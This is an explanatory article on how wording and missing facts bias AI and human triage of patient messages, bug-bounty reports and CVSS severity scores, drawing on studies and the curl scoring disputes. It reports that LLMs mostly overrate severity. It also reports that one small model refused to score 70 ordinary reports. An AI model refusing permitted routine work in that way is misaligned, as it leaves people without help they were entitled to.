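# Systematic biases when AI systems triage incomplete or poorly written reports

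## Triage, reports and the two ways wording can mislead

Triage means deciding which reports to act on first, which to leave until later and which to close. It is needed when reports arrive faster than people can check them. Emergency departments triage patients, clinics triage patients' messages, and software companies triage mail from people who believe they have found a security flaw. In each of these settings, a report is a text describing a possible problem. Organisations increasingly give part of the sorting to AI systems, often large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a system usually has only the text to work from. It cannot examine the patient, and often it cannot run the software.

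The decision then depends on wording, so a real problem may look trivial or imaginary if the person reporting it describes it badly, and a false or exaggerated one may look serious if they describe it well.

### A vulnerability report and a patient message

In 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian security researcher, found a way to post on the Facebook pages of people who were not his Facebook friends. He told Facebook's security team, which answered "this is not a bug". He then posted on the page of Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, and Facebook patched the hole, as Stern reported in *Researcher Hacks Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook Timeline to Report Bug* (2013). The team's answer was wrong but not absurd, because Shreateh had sent a link to a post he had already made without explaining how he had made it. Facebook was getting hundreds of reports a day, many of them "nonsense or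 misguided", according to Matt Jones, a company engineer quoted in TechWell's *Security Researcher Proves Facebook Bug by Hacking Zuckerberg’s Wall* (2013).

An invented message to a clinic reads: "hi can i get more of the heartburn tablets, been getting it on the stairs all week, goes off when i sit down". Someone reading quickly would see a request for a repeat prescription. But chest discomfort that comes with effort and fades with rest is a typical sign of narrowed heart arteries, and a nurse who noticed the mention of stairs would want to speak to the patient soon.

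Facebook's answer to Shreateh was a case of under-triage, which means ranking a problem as less serious or urgent than it is, or closing a valid report. Filing the clinic message with the prescriptions would be another. Over-triage means ranking a problem as more serious or urgent than it is, or accepting an invalid report. Both errors do harm. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes the five categories that Hong Kong's public emergency departments use to sort patients. A patient in category 3 should wait no more than 30 minutes and a patient in category 4 no more than 120, so placing a category 3 patient in category 4 can add an hour and a half to the wait. Ranking a patient too high diverts staff from sicker people and adds to the crowding.

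Much of the evidence on software comes from bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws, has its reviewers check the reports, and pays for the flaws they confirm. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed flaw so that, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains, professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), managed by the non-profit organisation FIRST, scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on ratings of the flaw's lasting qualities. Severity means how serious the problem would be if the report were true, which is separate from whether the report is true.

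### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a report "bad" may mean several things. An incomplete report lacks facts that the triage decision depends on. Shreateh left out the steps an engineer would need to repeat what he did, and the clinic message gives no age or medical history. Surface quality is spelling, grammar, layout and fluency. Framing is how the reporter presents the facts, including any claim about how serious they are. The patient frames a chest symptom as heartburn, while Shreateh called his find "a serious Facebook exploit" in his message to Zuckerberg, which Graham Cluley's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Facebook page hacked by peeved security researcher* reproduces. The reporter's reputation is what the reader knows, or thinks they know, about the person's record, and is not part of the text.

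Incomplete reports are often poorly written too, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which problem caused a mistake. Shreateh's report lacked detail, and his English was rough ("i has no other choice to make"). Joe Sullivan, Facebook's chief security officer at the time, denied that language had played any part. In a statement quoted in Cluley's *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won’t pay out to researcher*, he said that "the absence of detail made it look like yet another misrouted user report". Jones added that many of Facebook's best reports came from people whose English was not great. Sullivan's explanation may well be right, but one case cannot show it. Testing it would require sending the same incomplete report in fluent English and seeing whether the answer changed. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. It isolates the effect of a report's wording by leaving the relevant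 facts the same.

The best-known early attempt to separate these properties was a survey reported in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), by Bettenburg, Just and colleagues. It received 466 responses from developers and users of three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. The survey asked developers which problems they had met in bug reports, and which three had delayed them most. Among developers who had met a given problem, the share who put it in their top three was 79% for errors in the steps to reproduce a bug, 74% for incomplete information, 34% for unstructured text, 16% for bad grammar and zero for a missing spell check. One developer wrote, "The biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information."

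Developers said they cared about facts and hardly at all about spelling, but these were self-reports, and a reader can mark down a clumsy report without noticing. Some respondents did admit to weighing who was writing. One said that a well-known reporter with a good history gets more attention even for a vague report. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, by Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, found a similar pattern in records of what developers did. Microsoft was more likely to fix Windows bugs when their reporters had better reputations.

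The survey results are also a reason not to treat incompleteness as carelessness. Reporters ranked what developers need much as the developers themselves did (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but what the reporters supplied bore no relation to that ranking (−0.04). They knew that test cases would help, but said these were the hardest thing to provide. An incomplete report may simply come from someone who lacks the skill or tools to complete it, which doesn't make the flaw any less real.

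### Random error and systematic bias

Counting errors requires a reference label to compare each decision with, usually an earlier decision by an expert or a vendor. In Wong and Wong's study, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience set the labels by each reading the notes made at triage, without seeing which category the patient had received or what happened later. A third senior nurse settled disagreements.

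The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, an LLM, against these labels on 236 real cases from one hospital. With a prompt alone, and with the five categories grouped into three bands of urgency, the model placed 68 patients too high and 4 too low. The most important fact about these mistakes is that nearly all were in the same direction, which the 31% error rate alone would not show. When the researchers let the model look up the local guidelines and similar past cases, the counts fell to 30 and 3, so most of the remaining errors were still too high.

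An error is systematic if something about the report helps to predict whether the decision will be wrong, or in which direction, and random if nothing does. Random errors do harm, but they are spread across everyone, and a second reader will often catch them. A systematic error tends to recur whenever the same kind of report comes in. The Hong Kong model is biased in one direction, towards urgency, and a hospital might even prefer that to the reverse. Bias from wording is harder to spot because it affects particular writers. The overall error rate can be low, and errors in each direction equally common, while most of the misses fall on people who write badly.

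### Why wording is a hard cue to judge

Wording carries some information about whether a report is true, so a system that ignored it would lose that information. People who are confused about the software often write confusingly about it. For example, the lowest-rated Eclipse report in the sample that Bettenburg and colleagues published begins "I wand to create a new plugin in Eclipse using CDT", and it is a misfiled request for help rather than a bug report.

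Larger studies support this, more strongly for some properties than others. In *Chaff from the wheat*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 560,697 bug reports from five open-source projects, with completeness, readability, the text and the reporter's experience as separate groups of features. Given one valid and one invalid report, the classifier would score the valid one higher about 81% of the time. The text and the reporter's experience contributed most to this result. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 reports from 101 projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. Among the reports on which maintainers had reached a verdict, 60% of the most complete were valid, compared with 49% of the middle group and 38% of the least complete. Completeness is a useful cue, but if a rule closed every report in the least complete group,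 nearly two in five of the reports it closed would be valid.

Fluency is a weaker cue than completeness, and LLMs have weakened it further, since anyone can now produce a report in the expected form. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the problem, argues that good writing used to go with careful analysis, and that reviewers must now work out whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw. Liu and colleagues found that reporters who used AI to reproduce a bug had more than twice the odds of a valid report, whereas using AI to write the report made no detectable difference. Reports with AI involvement were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but no more likely to be valid.

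An invented example shows how a cue can help on average and still fail the people it misdescribes. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real. Of the real ones, 40 are well written and 10 are badly written. Of the 950 false ones, 500 are well written and 450 are badly written. An AI system triages them as follows.

| Invented reports | Number | Accepted | Closed | Wrong decisions |
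|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, well written | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Real, badly written | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| False, polished | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| False, rough | 450 | 9 | 441 | 2% |

The system triages 93.3% of the 1,000 reports correctly, but closing every report unread would be correct for 95%. Only 42 of the 101 reports it accepts are real, and it is four times as likely to close a badly written real report as a well-written real one.

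A second invented system holds all reports to one standard, accepting 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones however they are written. It misses one badly written real report instead of four, but it accepts 45 rough false reports instead of 9, and its accuracy drops to 90%. The first system's strictness towards rough writing therefore saves the company 36 wasted checks but makes it miss three more real flaws. This is a bad trade if missing one flaw does more harm than a dozen wasted checks, as it surely does for a serious vulnerability. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in harm because it counts every mistake equally.

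An ordinary audit would not reveal the problem either. Among the reports that the stricter system accepts, 42% of the well-written ones and 40% of the badly written ones are real, so reviewers would see little difference. Among the reports it closes, 0.9% of each group are real. To see the gap, reviewers would have to find the real reports among the closed ones and compare how many of the real reports in each group the system lost.

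Published accuracy figures can make a system look better than it is in the same way. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge a test set of 1,989 as valid or invalid. It was right 82% of the time, but about 86% of the reports were valid, so accepting all of them would have been more accurate. GPT-5 leaned strongly towards over-triage, recognising 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones.

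Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models rely on surface patterns in the language, but their experiment did not vary the wording, so it cannot confirm this. Some of their other results suggest that the models may have accepted many invalid reports because they did not know the reviewers' rules, rather than because they were credulous. Many of the misjudged reports concerned systems that the company had excluded from its bounty, which a reader could not know from the report alone. In one category of flaw, the researchers gave GPT-5 similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejection, and the share of invalid reports it recognised rose from 29% to 86%.

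The reference labels can themselves be wrong. Zheng and colleagues also looked at 259 pairs of closely similar reports that had met with different outcomes. In 155 pairs the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in about 66 the reporter with the lower reputation did; the rest were ties. Part of this gap is expected, because HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation for each resolved report and lowers it for spam, and some pairs went to different companies with different rules. Still, if human reviewers do give known names the benefit of the doubt, the labels include that bias. The 38% reported by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. If a maintainer rejected a report because they could not understand it, it counts as invalid whether or not the bug was there, and an AI system that also rejects it will be scored as correct.

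## Short vulnerability descriptions and disputed CVSS scores

Scoring the severity of a software flaw is a triage task that people often do from text alone. A CVE record may describe its flaw in one or two sentences, and the person scoring it may never have used the software. If the description omits a fact the score depends on, the scorer has to guess, because the basic CVSS form has no option for "unknown".

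### How eight ratings make one score

In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer rates eight properties of a flaw, called the base metrics. Each rating except the one for scope corresponds to a fixed number.

| Base metric | What the scorer rates | Ratings and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
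| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to take part, for example by clicking a link | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
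| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter information | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the formula. (NVD is the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, runs.) For a flaw with unchanged scope:

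Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, low and high privileges have weights of 0.68 and 0.50, and the impact becomes 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, where B is the expression in square brackets above. The scorer then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before capping it.

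Scorers write their ratings as a string of abbreviations called a vector, in which AV:N means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network. If the vector begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, the attacker needs neither an account nor a victim's help. When such a flaw also has unchanged scope and all three kinds of damage rated high, its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. CVSS labels scores of 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

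If only the attack vector changes, from network to local, exploitability falls to 2.52 and the score to 8.4, which is High. A local attacker needs access to the machine itself or needs someone to open a file on it. If the attacker had to handle the device physically, the score would be 6.8, or Medium. When a description doesn't say how an attacker reaches the flaw, the severity could therefore be Critical, High or Medium, even if the scorer knows everything else.

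NIST (2022) notes that the experts who maintain the CVSS equations rely on their own opinion to set the weights, because no ground truth has been available.

### Experienced scorers disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 current CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' scoring experience. They randomly split the participants into groups of 97 and 99 and gave each person four short descriptions of real vulnerabilities. They focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three metrics that experts had told them cause disputes, and used the ratings in FIRST's published worked examples as the correct answers.

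Two of the flaws, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Google Chrome, let a malicious PDF run code on the victim's computer. By FIRST's reasoning, the attack vector is local for Acrobat, which opens a document on the machine, and network for Chrome. About 40% of participants rated Acrobat as network, and about 30% rated Chrome as local. Either mistake changes the score by one point, because a local vector gives 7.8 and a network vector gives 8.8.

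The participants did worse on stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and it runs for every visitor. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed. With that split, two participants picked at random would give the same rating about 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if they rated at random. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it.

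Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68% of these participants changed the severity label of at least one flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 labels (43%) changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, since Wunder and colleagues picked cases they expected to divide people. Most participants found the descriptions clear, and many disagreed about the rules, so missing facts were not the main cause of the disagreement.

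Missing facts mattered more for attack complexity, privileges required and the three impact metrics, which the researchers had set aside because rating them takes knowledge of the particular software. Participants still had to rate these metrics, and they complained about missing context 67 times for the impact metrics, 18 times for attack complexity and 16 times for privileges required. They made only 20 such complaints about attack vector, scope and user interaction combined.

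### Two curl bugs that NVD scored 9.8

The curl project's free software for transferring data over the internet has more than twenty billion installations. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published accounts of several of his disputes with the people who score the severity of curl's vulnerabilities.

CVE-2020-19909 concerned a bug in the option that sets how many seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and an absurdly large number overflowed, so curl might retry after a few minutes instead of waiting practically forever. A user reported this in 2019, and the team fixed it as an ordinary bug. Four years later someone obtained a CVE record for it. The description was about 100 characters long and mentioned an integer overflow "via crafted value as the retry delay". NVD scored it 9.8, using the vector worked through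 above. Stenberg (2023) objected furiously in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*.

*Bogus CVE follow-ups* (Stenberg, 2023) reproduces NVD's explanation of its score. NVD said that information about the flaw had been "particularly sparse" and that its policy is to assume the worst case when facts are missing or unclear, so as not to under-report the severity. Stenberg answered that there was no attack to score, because nobody would type such a number except to trigger the bug, and an early retry harms no one. After reading public discussion of the bug, NVD changed five of the eight ratings and proposed lowering the score from 9.8 to 3.3. MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE list, refused to withdraw the record, arguing that an overflow that makes curl retry far more often than requested can cause a denial of service.

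NVD's policy is to over-triage. There is a case for this, since missing a serious flaw can do more harm than an unnecessary check, but a CVSS vector doesn't show whether someone established a rating or assumed it. False alarms also do harm. *CVSS is dead to us* (Stenberg, 2025) describes users deleting parts of their operating systems to silence security scanners, and companies whose contracts require them to deal with every alert within a set number of days.

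In the second dispute, over CVE-2023-27536, both sides accepted that the flaw was real. The curl library keeps connections open for reuse, but it failed to check whether a program had since changed a particular login setting. A later request could therefore go out with the wrong permissions. The project's advisory, *GSS delegation too eager connection reuse* (2023), rated the flaw Low. NVD first scored it 9.8, then lowered the score to 7.2 after Stenberg complained.

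*NVD damage continued* (Stenberg, 2023) argues for two more changes. Stenberg argued that attack complexity should be high because the flaw needs a working connection followed by a second one with a different setting, and he knew of no application that behaved like that. He also argued that the privileges required should be high because the attacker would already need the same user's credentials. NVD accepted one change, which brought the score to 5.9. Judging by the formula, this was the change to attack complexity, which gives 5.9 with the rest of Stenberg's ratings, whereas high privileges alone would have given 4.9. For the other change, NVD asked him to publish his explanation, since nothing published about the flaw supported it.

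NVD's demand was reasonable in one respect, because outsiders cannot check a score that rests on a maintainer's word. Stenberg replied, correctly, that the source code was public and anyone could test his claims, but that is a lot of work for someone with many other flaws to score. Even if NVD had accepted both changes, the score would have been 4.4, still Medium. The curl team chose Low mainly because almost nobody would ever meet the conditions for the flaw, and the base score doesn't account for how common a configuration is. A better description could therefore have resolved the disagreement over individual metric ratings, but not the one over overall severity.

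The US cybersecurity agency CISA later began adding scores to records that lacked them, and the disputes continued. In December 2024 it gave a score of 9.1 to CVE-2024-11053, another flaw that curl had rated Low. Stenberg proposed 5.3, and CISA lowered the score to 3.4 the same day, according to the timeline in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* (Stenberg, 2024). According to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, CISA considers it a duty to complete records it regards as incomplete, even though CVE records don't have to include a score.

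### How NVD scores entries in late 2026

NVD aimed to analyse every CVE until April 2026, when NIST abandoned that goal, citing record growth in the number of CVEs. SC Media reported that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. NIST now routinely adds scores and product details only to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. It aims to deal with known exploited flaws within one working day, and it marks flaws outside these three groups "Not Scheduled".

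SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST has also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that already have a score from the organisation that registered them, which is often the software's maker. This should prevent some disputes like curl's, but it also removes a second opinion, and a vendor has reasons to prefer a low score. Many other CVEs now have no score and may never get one from NVD, which makes automatic scoring attractive.

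### What LLMs can and cannot read from a description

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested six LLMs on more than 31,000 CVE entries from 2019 onwards. Each prompt contained a vulnerability description and two solved examples, and the model had to give the eight CVSS ratings. The researchers withheld the CVE number because a trial had shown that models used it to recall the published vector. They used the ratings in the CVE list as reference labels. GPT-5 did best overall.

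| Metric | Accuracy of always giving the commonest rating | GPT-5 | Weakest of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 56.5% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 58.5% |
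| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 51.1% |

The models did well on user interaction and attack vector, which descriptions often reveal with a phrase such as "remote attacker" or "clicks a link". They did badly on availability and on privileges required, where they confused "none" with "low". The 84.7% for attack complexity is less impressive when compared with the first column, and the other five models would all have done better by answering "low" every time.

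GPT-5's accuracy averaged 79% over the eight metrics, but its share of fully correct vectors was lower, because a vector is correct only if all eight ratings are. If its errors on different metrics were independent, about 15% of its vectors would be fully correct. The errors are probably not independent, so the real share is likely to be higher, but it cannot exceed 68%, GPT-5's accuracy on the availability metric.

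The models also tended to fail on the same entries. All six misjudged availability in 28.7% of entries, and GPT-5 did so in 32%, so roughly nine in ten of its availability errors were shared by all the other models. (The overlap figures are approximate. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six were wrong about attack complexity in 17.9% of cases, which is impossible on the full set because GPT-5 was wrong in only 15.3%.) Training another classifier to combine the six models' answers raised average accuracy on the test entries only from 78.6% to 79.5%. A company that asked a second LLM to check the first would therefore catch few of these errors.

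Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the shared errors mainly to the descriptions. They asked GPT-4o to explain its errors on a small sample of entries. Its answers cited missing details (such as the privileges an attacker needs), vague phrases, and a tendency to generalise from similar flaws. For example, "Arguments can be provided" leaves unclear who can provide them, and the model had defaulted to low complexity and no privileges. This is weak evidence, because an LLM asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason had any effect. However, the defaults it described resemble NVD's worst-case policy and would push scores in the same direction.

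Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, found a similar divide between metrics. They compared seven LLMs with classifiers that convert a description into numbers and learn from previously scored entries how those numbers relate to ratings. According to the summary in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), the LLMs did better on attack vector and attack complexity, while the trained classifiers did better on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that the study's prompts included the CVE number, so some of the LLMs' correct answers may have come from memory.

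The classifiers' advantage on impact may come from having learned what certain kinds of flaw actually tend to do. Or they may have learned what scorers usually enter when the description doesn't state the impact, such as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability when the flaw is an integer overflow. Accuracy against published ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a prediction that matches the rating counts as correct either way.

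### Whether longer descriptions would help

Jafarikhah and colleagues found little sign that fuller descriptions reduce errors, as they should if missing facts cause them. The descriptions ranged from 28 to 3,810 characters, with a median of 271. Accuracy did not correlate strongly with their length, the number of organisations and products they named (a correlation of 0.048), or a measure of how much information their words carried. In a trial on 1,000 entries, adding the affected product and the class of weakness in structured form also helped little. The researchers concluded that the description already covered most of what these fields contained, and left the fields out of the main test.

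So a longer description does not necessarily make a flaw easier to score. A description may be long because it lists forty affected versions, or because the flaw is complicated, which also makes it harder to score. NVD's *CVE-2023-27536* page describes the disputed curl flaw in about 500 characters, nearly twice the median. It names the setting, the affected protocols and the safest workaround, but not the privileges an attacker would need, which NVD asked Stenberg to document.

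None of this shows that adding the right fact would fail to improve the ratings. A direct test would take entries whose true ratings are known, give half of them an extra sentence stating the privileges required, give the rest an irrelevant sentence of equal length, and compare the resulting ratings. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that better context is the most important factor in accurate scoring, but leave enriching the descriptions to future work. The retry-delay bug provides some evidence for human scorers, since NVD changed five ratings after public discussion supplied the missing facts. More text can also introduce new distortions, particularly in bug-bounty reports, whose writers may earn more from a higher score.

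### Why matching the published score proves little

All these accuracy figures count a rating as correct if it matches the one on record. An LLM that scored the retry-delay bug at 9.8 would have counted as correct in August 2023 but wrong a few weeks later, after NVD revised its score, even though the software hadn't changed. An LLM that gave the correct score from the start would have counted as wrong until that revision. Where a scorer filled gaps by assuming the worst, a model counts as correct if it makes the same assumption.

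The records also reflect the habits of many scorers. A few hundred organisations can register CVEs, and trained people in Wunder and colleagues' study applied the same rules differently. One participant admitted to choosing a "physical" attack vector just to bring the overall score down to Low. On the stored cross-site scripting flaw, a model that always followed FIRST's guidance would have agreed with a randomly chosen participant only 58% of the time. If one of the other 42% had supplied the label, the model's correct answer would have counted as an error.

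In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies, which drew their labels mainly from public vulnerability records. Many of those records may have been in the models' training data, and the models' advantage over older methods varied from one period to another. The reviewers recommend using such systems to support analysts rather than replace them.

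Even a nonexistent flaw can have a published score. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached NVD, and one had a score of 10. On a benchmark built from those records, a model would score better by giving the highest possible severity to a nonexistent flaw.

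## How LLMs score the damage claimed in bug-bounty reports

A bug-bounty report usually contains far more than a CVE description. It gives steps for reproducing the flaw, often a proof of concept (a demonstration that someone can trigger it), and an account of the damage it could do. Much of this is context that scorers lack when they work from CVE descriptions. But the writer has a financial interest in a high score, because bounties typically rise with severity.

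Raw reports are also harder to score than tidy ones. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, a small language model trained on NVD's descriptions missed the official score by an average of 0.89 points on other NVD descriptions and 1.31 points on early public reports of flaws that did not yet have a CVE number. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested LLMs on bug-bounty reports and examined both the number and direction of their errors.

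### A test on 240 reports

Feng and colleagues took 240 public reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform now devoted to AI and machine-learning software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a full CVSS vector for each report during triage, and the researchers used the resulting score as the reference label. The sample kept the platform's mix of severities, with 43 Critical reports, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one that scored 0.

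The eight models ranged from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1 model to four small ones that a vendor could run on its own machines. Vendors have reason to do this because unpublished reports describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The researchers tested four prompts: a bare request for a score, a request with instructions to reason through the metrics step by step, and each of these with a worked example added. DeepSeek-R1 reasons unprompted, so it got only the two prompts without those instructions, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) the four small models on 4,041 other reports and their scores.

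| Method | Correct severity labels (of 240) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model predicting the label | 87 | 36.25% |
| Always answering Medium | 94 | 39.17% |
| Word-frequency model predicting the score | 103 | 42.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best prompt | 105 | 43.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, best prompt | 109 | 45.42% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 119 | 49.58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best prompt | 119 | 49.58% |
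| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 135 | 56.25% |

The best prompting result got 25 more reports right than answering Medium every time would have. With a sample of 240, each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so that result's lead over the word-frequency model that predicted scores is barely outside the margin. Changing the prompt changed GPT-4o's result by only five points. Small models gained more from a worked example, but mainly because they gave fewer unusable answers. Without an example, the small Llama model refused to score 70 of the reports.

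The 56.25% is an upper bound because the researchers used the same 240 reports to choose the best of several training set-ups and to produce the final result. When a set-up is chosen this way, part of its lead over the others is luck, which would not carry over to new reports.

Some errors were arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0, and the Llama model also invented a numerical weight for scope, which has none. A vendor can remove these errors by asking the model only for the eight ratings and using ordinary software to apply the formula.

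### Errors that lean upwards

Across the 30 combinations, models scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports too high, and between 7.2% and 47.9% too low. An overestimation rate of 45.4% is little evidence of bias by itself, because a scorer with random errors would also overestimate nearly half of the reports. The combination that underestimated 47.9% can have overestimated at most 52.1%, so at least one combination was close to balanced. Overall, though, Feng and colleagues found that overestimates were far more common than underestimates. In the worst combination, 41.6% of the answers were off by at least two severity levels, such as rating a Low flaw as High.

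The bias toward higher ratings is clearest for Low reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none rated more than ten reports Low in total. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High. Not all of them overused the top rating, though, as Qwen2.5-7B rated only two reports Critical when 43 were.

The two word-frequency models instead placed most reports in Medium, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the upward drift is specific to LLMs. However, in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) found a similar upward drift in a word-frequency classifier. They trained a small LLM and several word-frequency classifiers on CVE descriptions from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on 36,325 from 2024. The LLM overshot the official scores by 0.33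 points on average, and so did a simple classifier that predicted each metric separately and then applied the CVSS formula. NVD had given 10.5% of these flaws a score of 9.8, while the LLM gave that score to 20.0% and the classifier to 17.7%. Another word-frequency method, which estimated the score directly, overshot by only 0.08.

Some of the drift probably comes from LLMs choosing the most likely rating for each metric. If most flaws of a certain kind are easy to exploit and do serious damage, an LLM that does this will give the same very high score to all of them, including the exceptions. This can happen even when no one is trying to persuade the LLM, since CVE descriptions don't argue for a bounty.

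### Possible damage read as actual damage

To look for other causes of error, Feng and colleagues closely examined four reports, three chosen at random and the one that scored 0. They compared each model's reasons for its ratings with the agreed vector and sorted the errors into three kinds of confusion.

One report described a path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker write files outside a program's intended folder. The reporter noted that an attacker could, for instance, plant SSH keys to log in, or a web shell, which is a web page that runs commands. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because overwriting a file reveals nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating chose "high". DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files could lead to running code, which could lead to reading data.

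FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to count only damage they are confident an attacker can cause. In its example, a flaw in a web server reveals the administrator's password to any remote attacker. The score is 7.5, because only confidentiality is lost. The attacker might use the password to take over the machine, but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login page. An analyst who assumed a takeover was possible would rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, and the score would be 9.8.

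The guide lets analysts follow a chain of consequences when the facts support it. In a companion example, the person who obtains the password already has an ordinary account on the machine. That person can obviously log out and log back in as the administrator, so all three kinds of damage are high. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could also have been right, since a planted key gives access if the server accepts SSH logins and the program can write to the right folder. But the model wrongly treated a consequence that the reporter had only suggested as one that the report had established.

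### Severe damage read as a change of scope

The scope metric records whether the damage crosses from one security authority into another, regardless of how much damage there is. An attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine and reads files on the host computer changes the scope, because separate systems control access to the two.

Feng and colleagues tested this with an example from the CVSS specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on the computer. The correct scope is "unchanged", since Word and the files it opens come under the same authority. All eight models answered "changed". GPT-4o's explanation was that the damage "crosses the application boundary" into the operating system. For a typical malicious document that does serious damage of all three kinds, this mistake raises the score from 7.8 to 8.6.

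A newer model got the Word question right, though it may have remembered the answer, which is in the public specification. The scope rule also depends on fine distinctions. According to FIRST, a document reader that exposes the operating system's files leaves the scope unchanged, but a web application that normally confines users to its own pages changes the scope if a flaw lets them reach the same files. Experienced human scorers also disagree about the rule.

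This confusion probably doesn't explain much of the general drift. When Jafarikhah and colleagues tested LLMs on short CVE descriptions, most of the models tended towards "unchanged", the more common rating. A dramatic account of the damage might reverse that tendency, but nobody has compared the two kinds of text on the same flaws.

### Missing facts read as the worst case

Models often described a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher rating. GPT-4o's output explicitly described this approach as conservative. Some of the missing details were behind dead links, and reporters had left out others because they assumed the vendor would know them.

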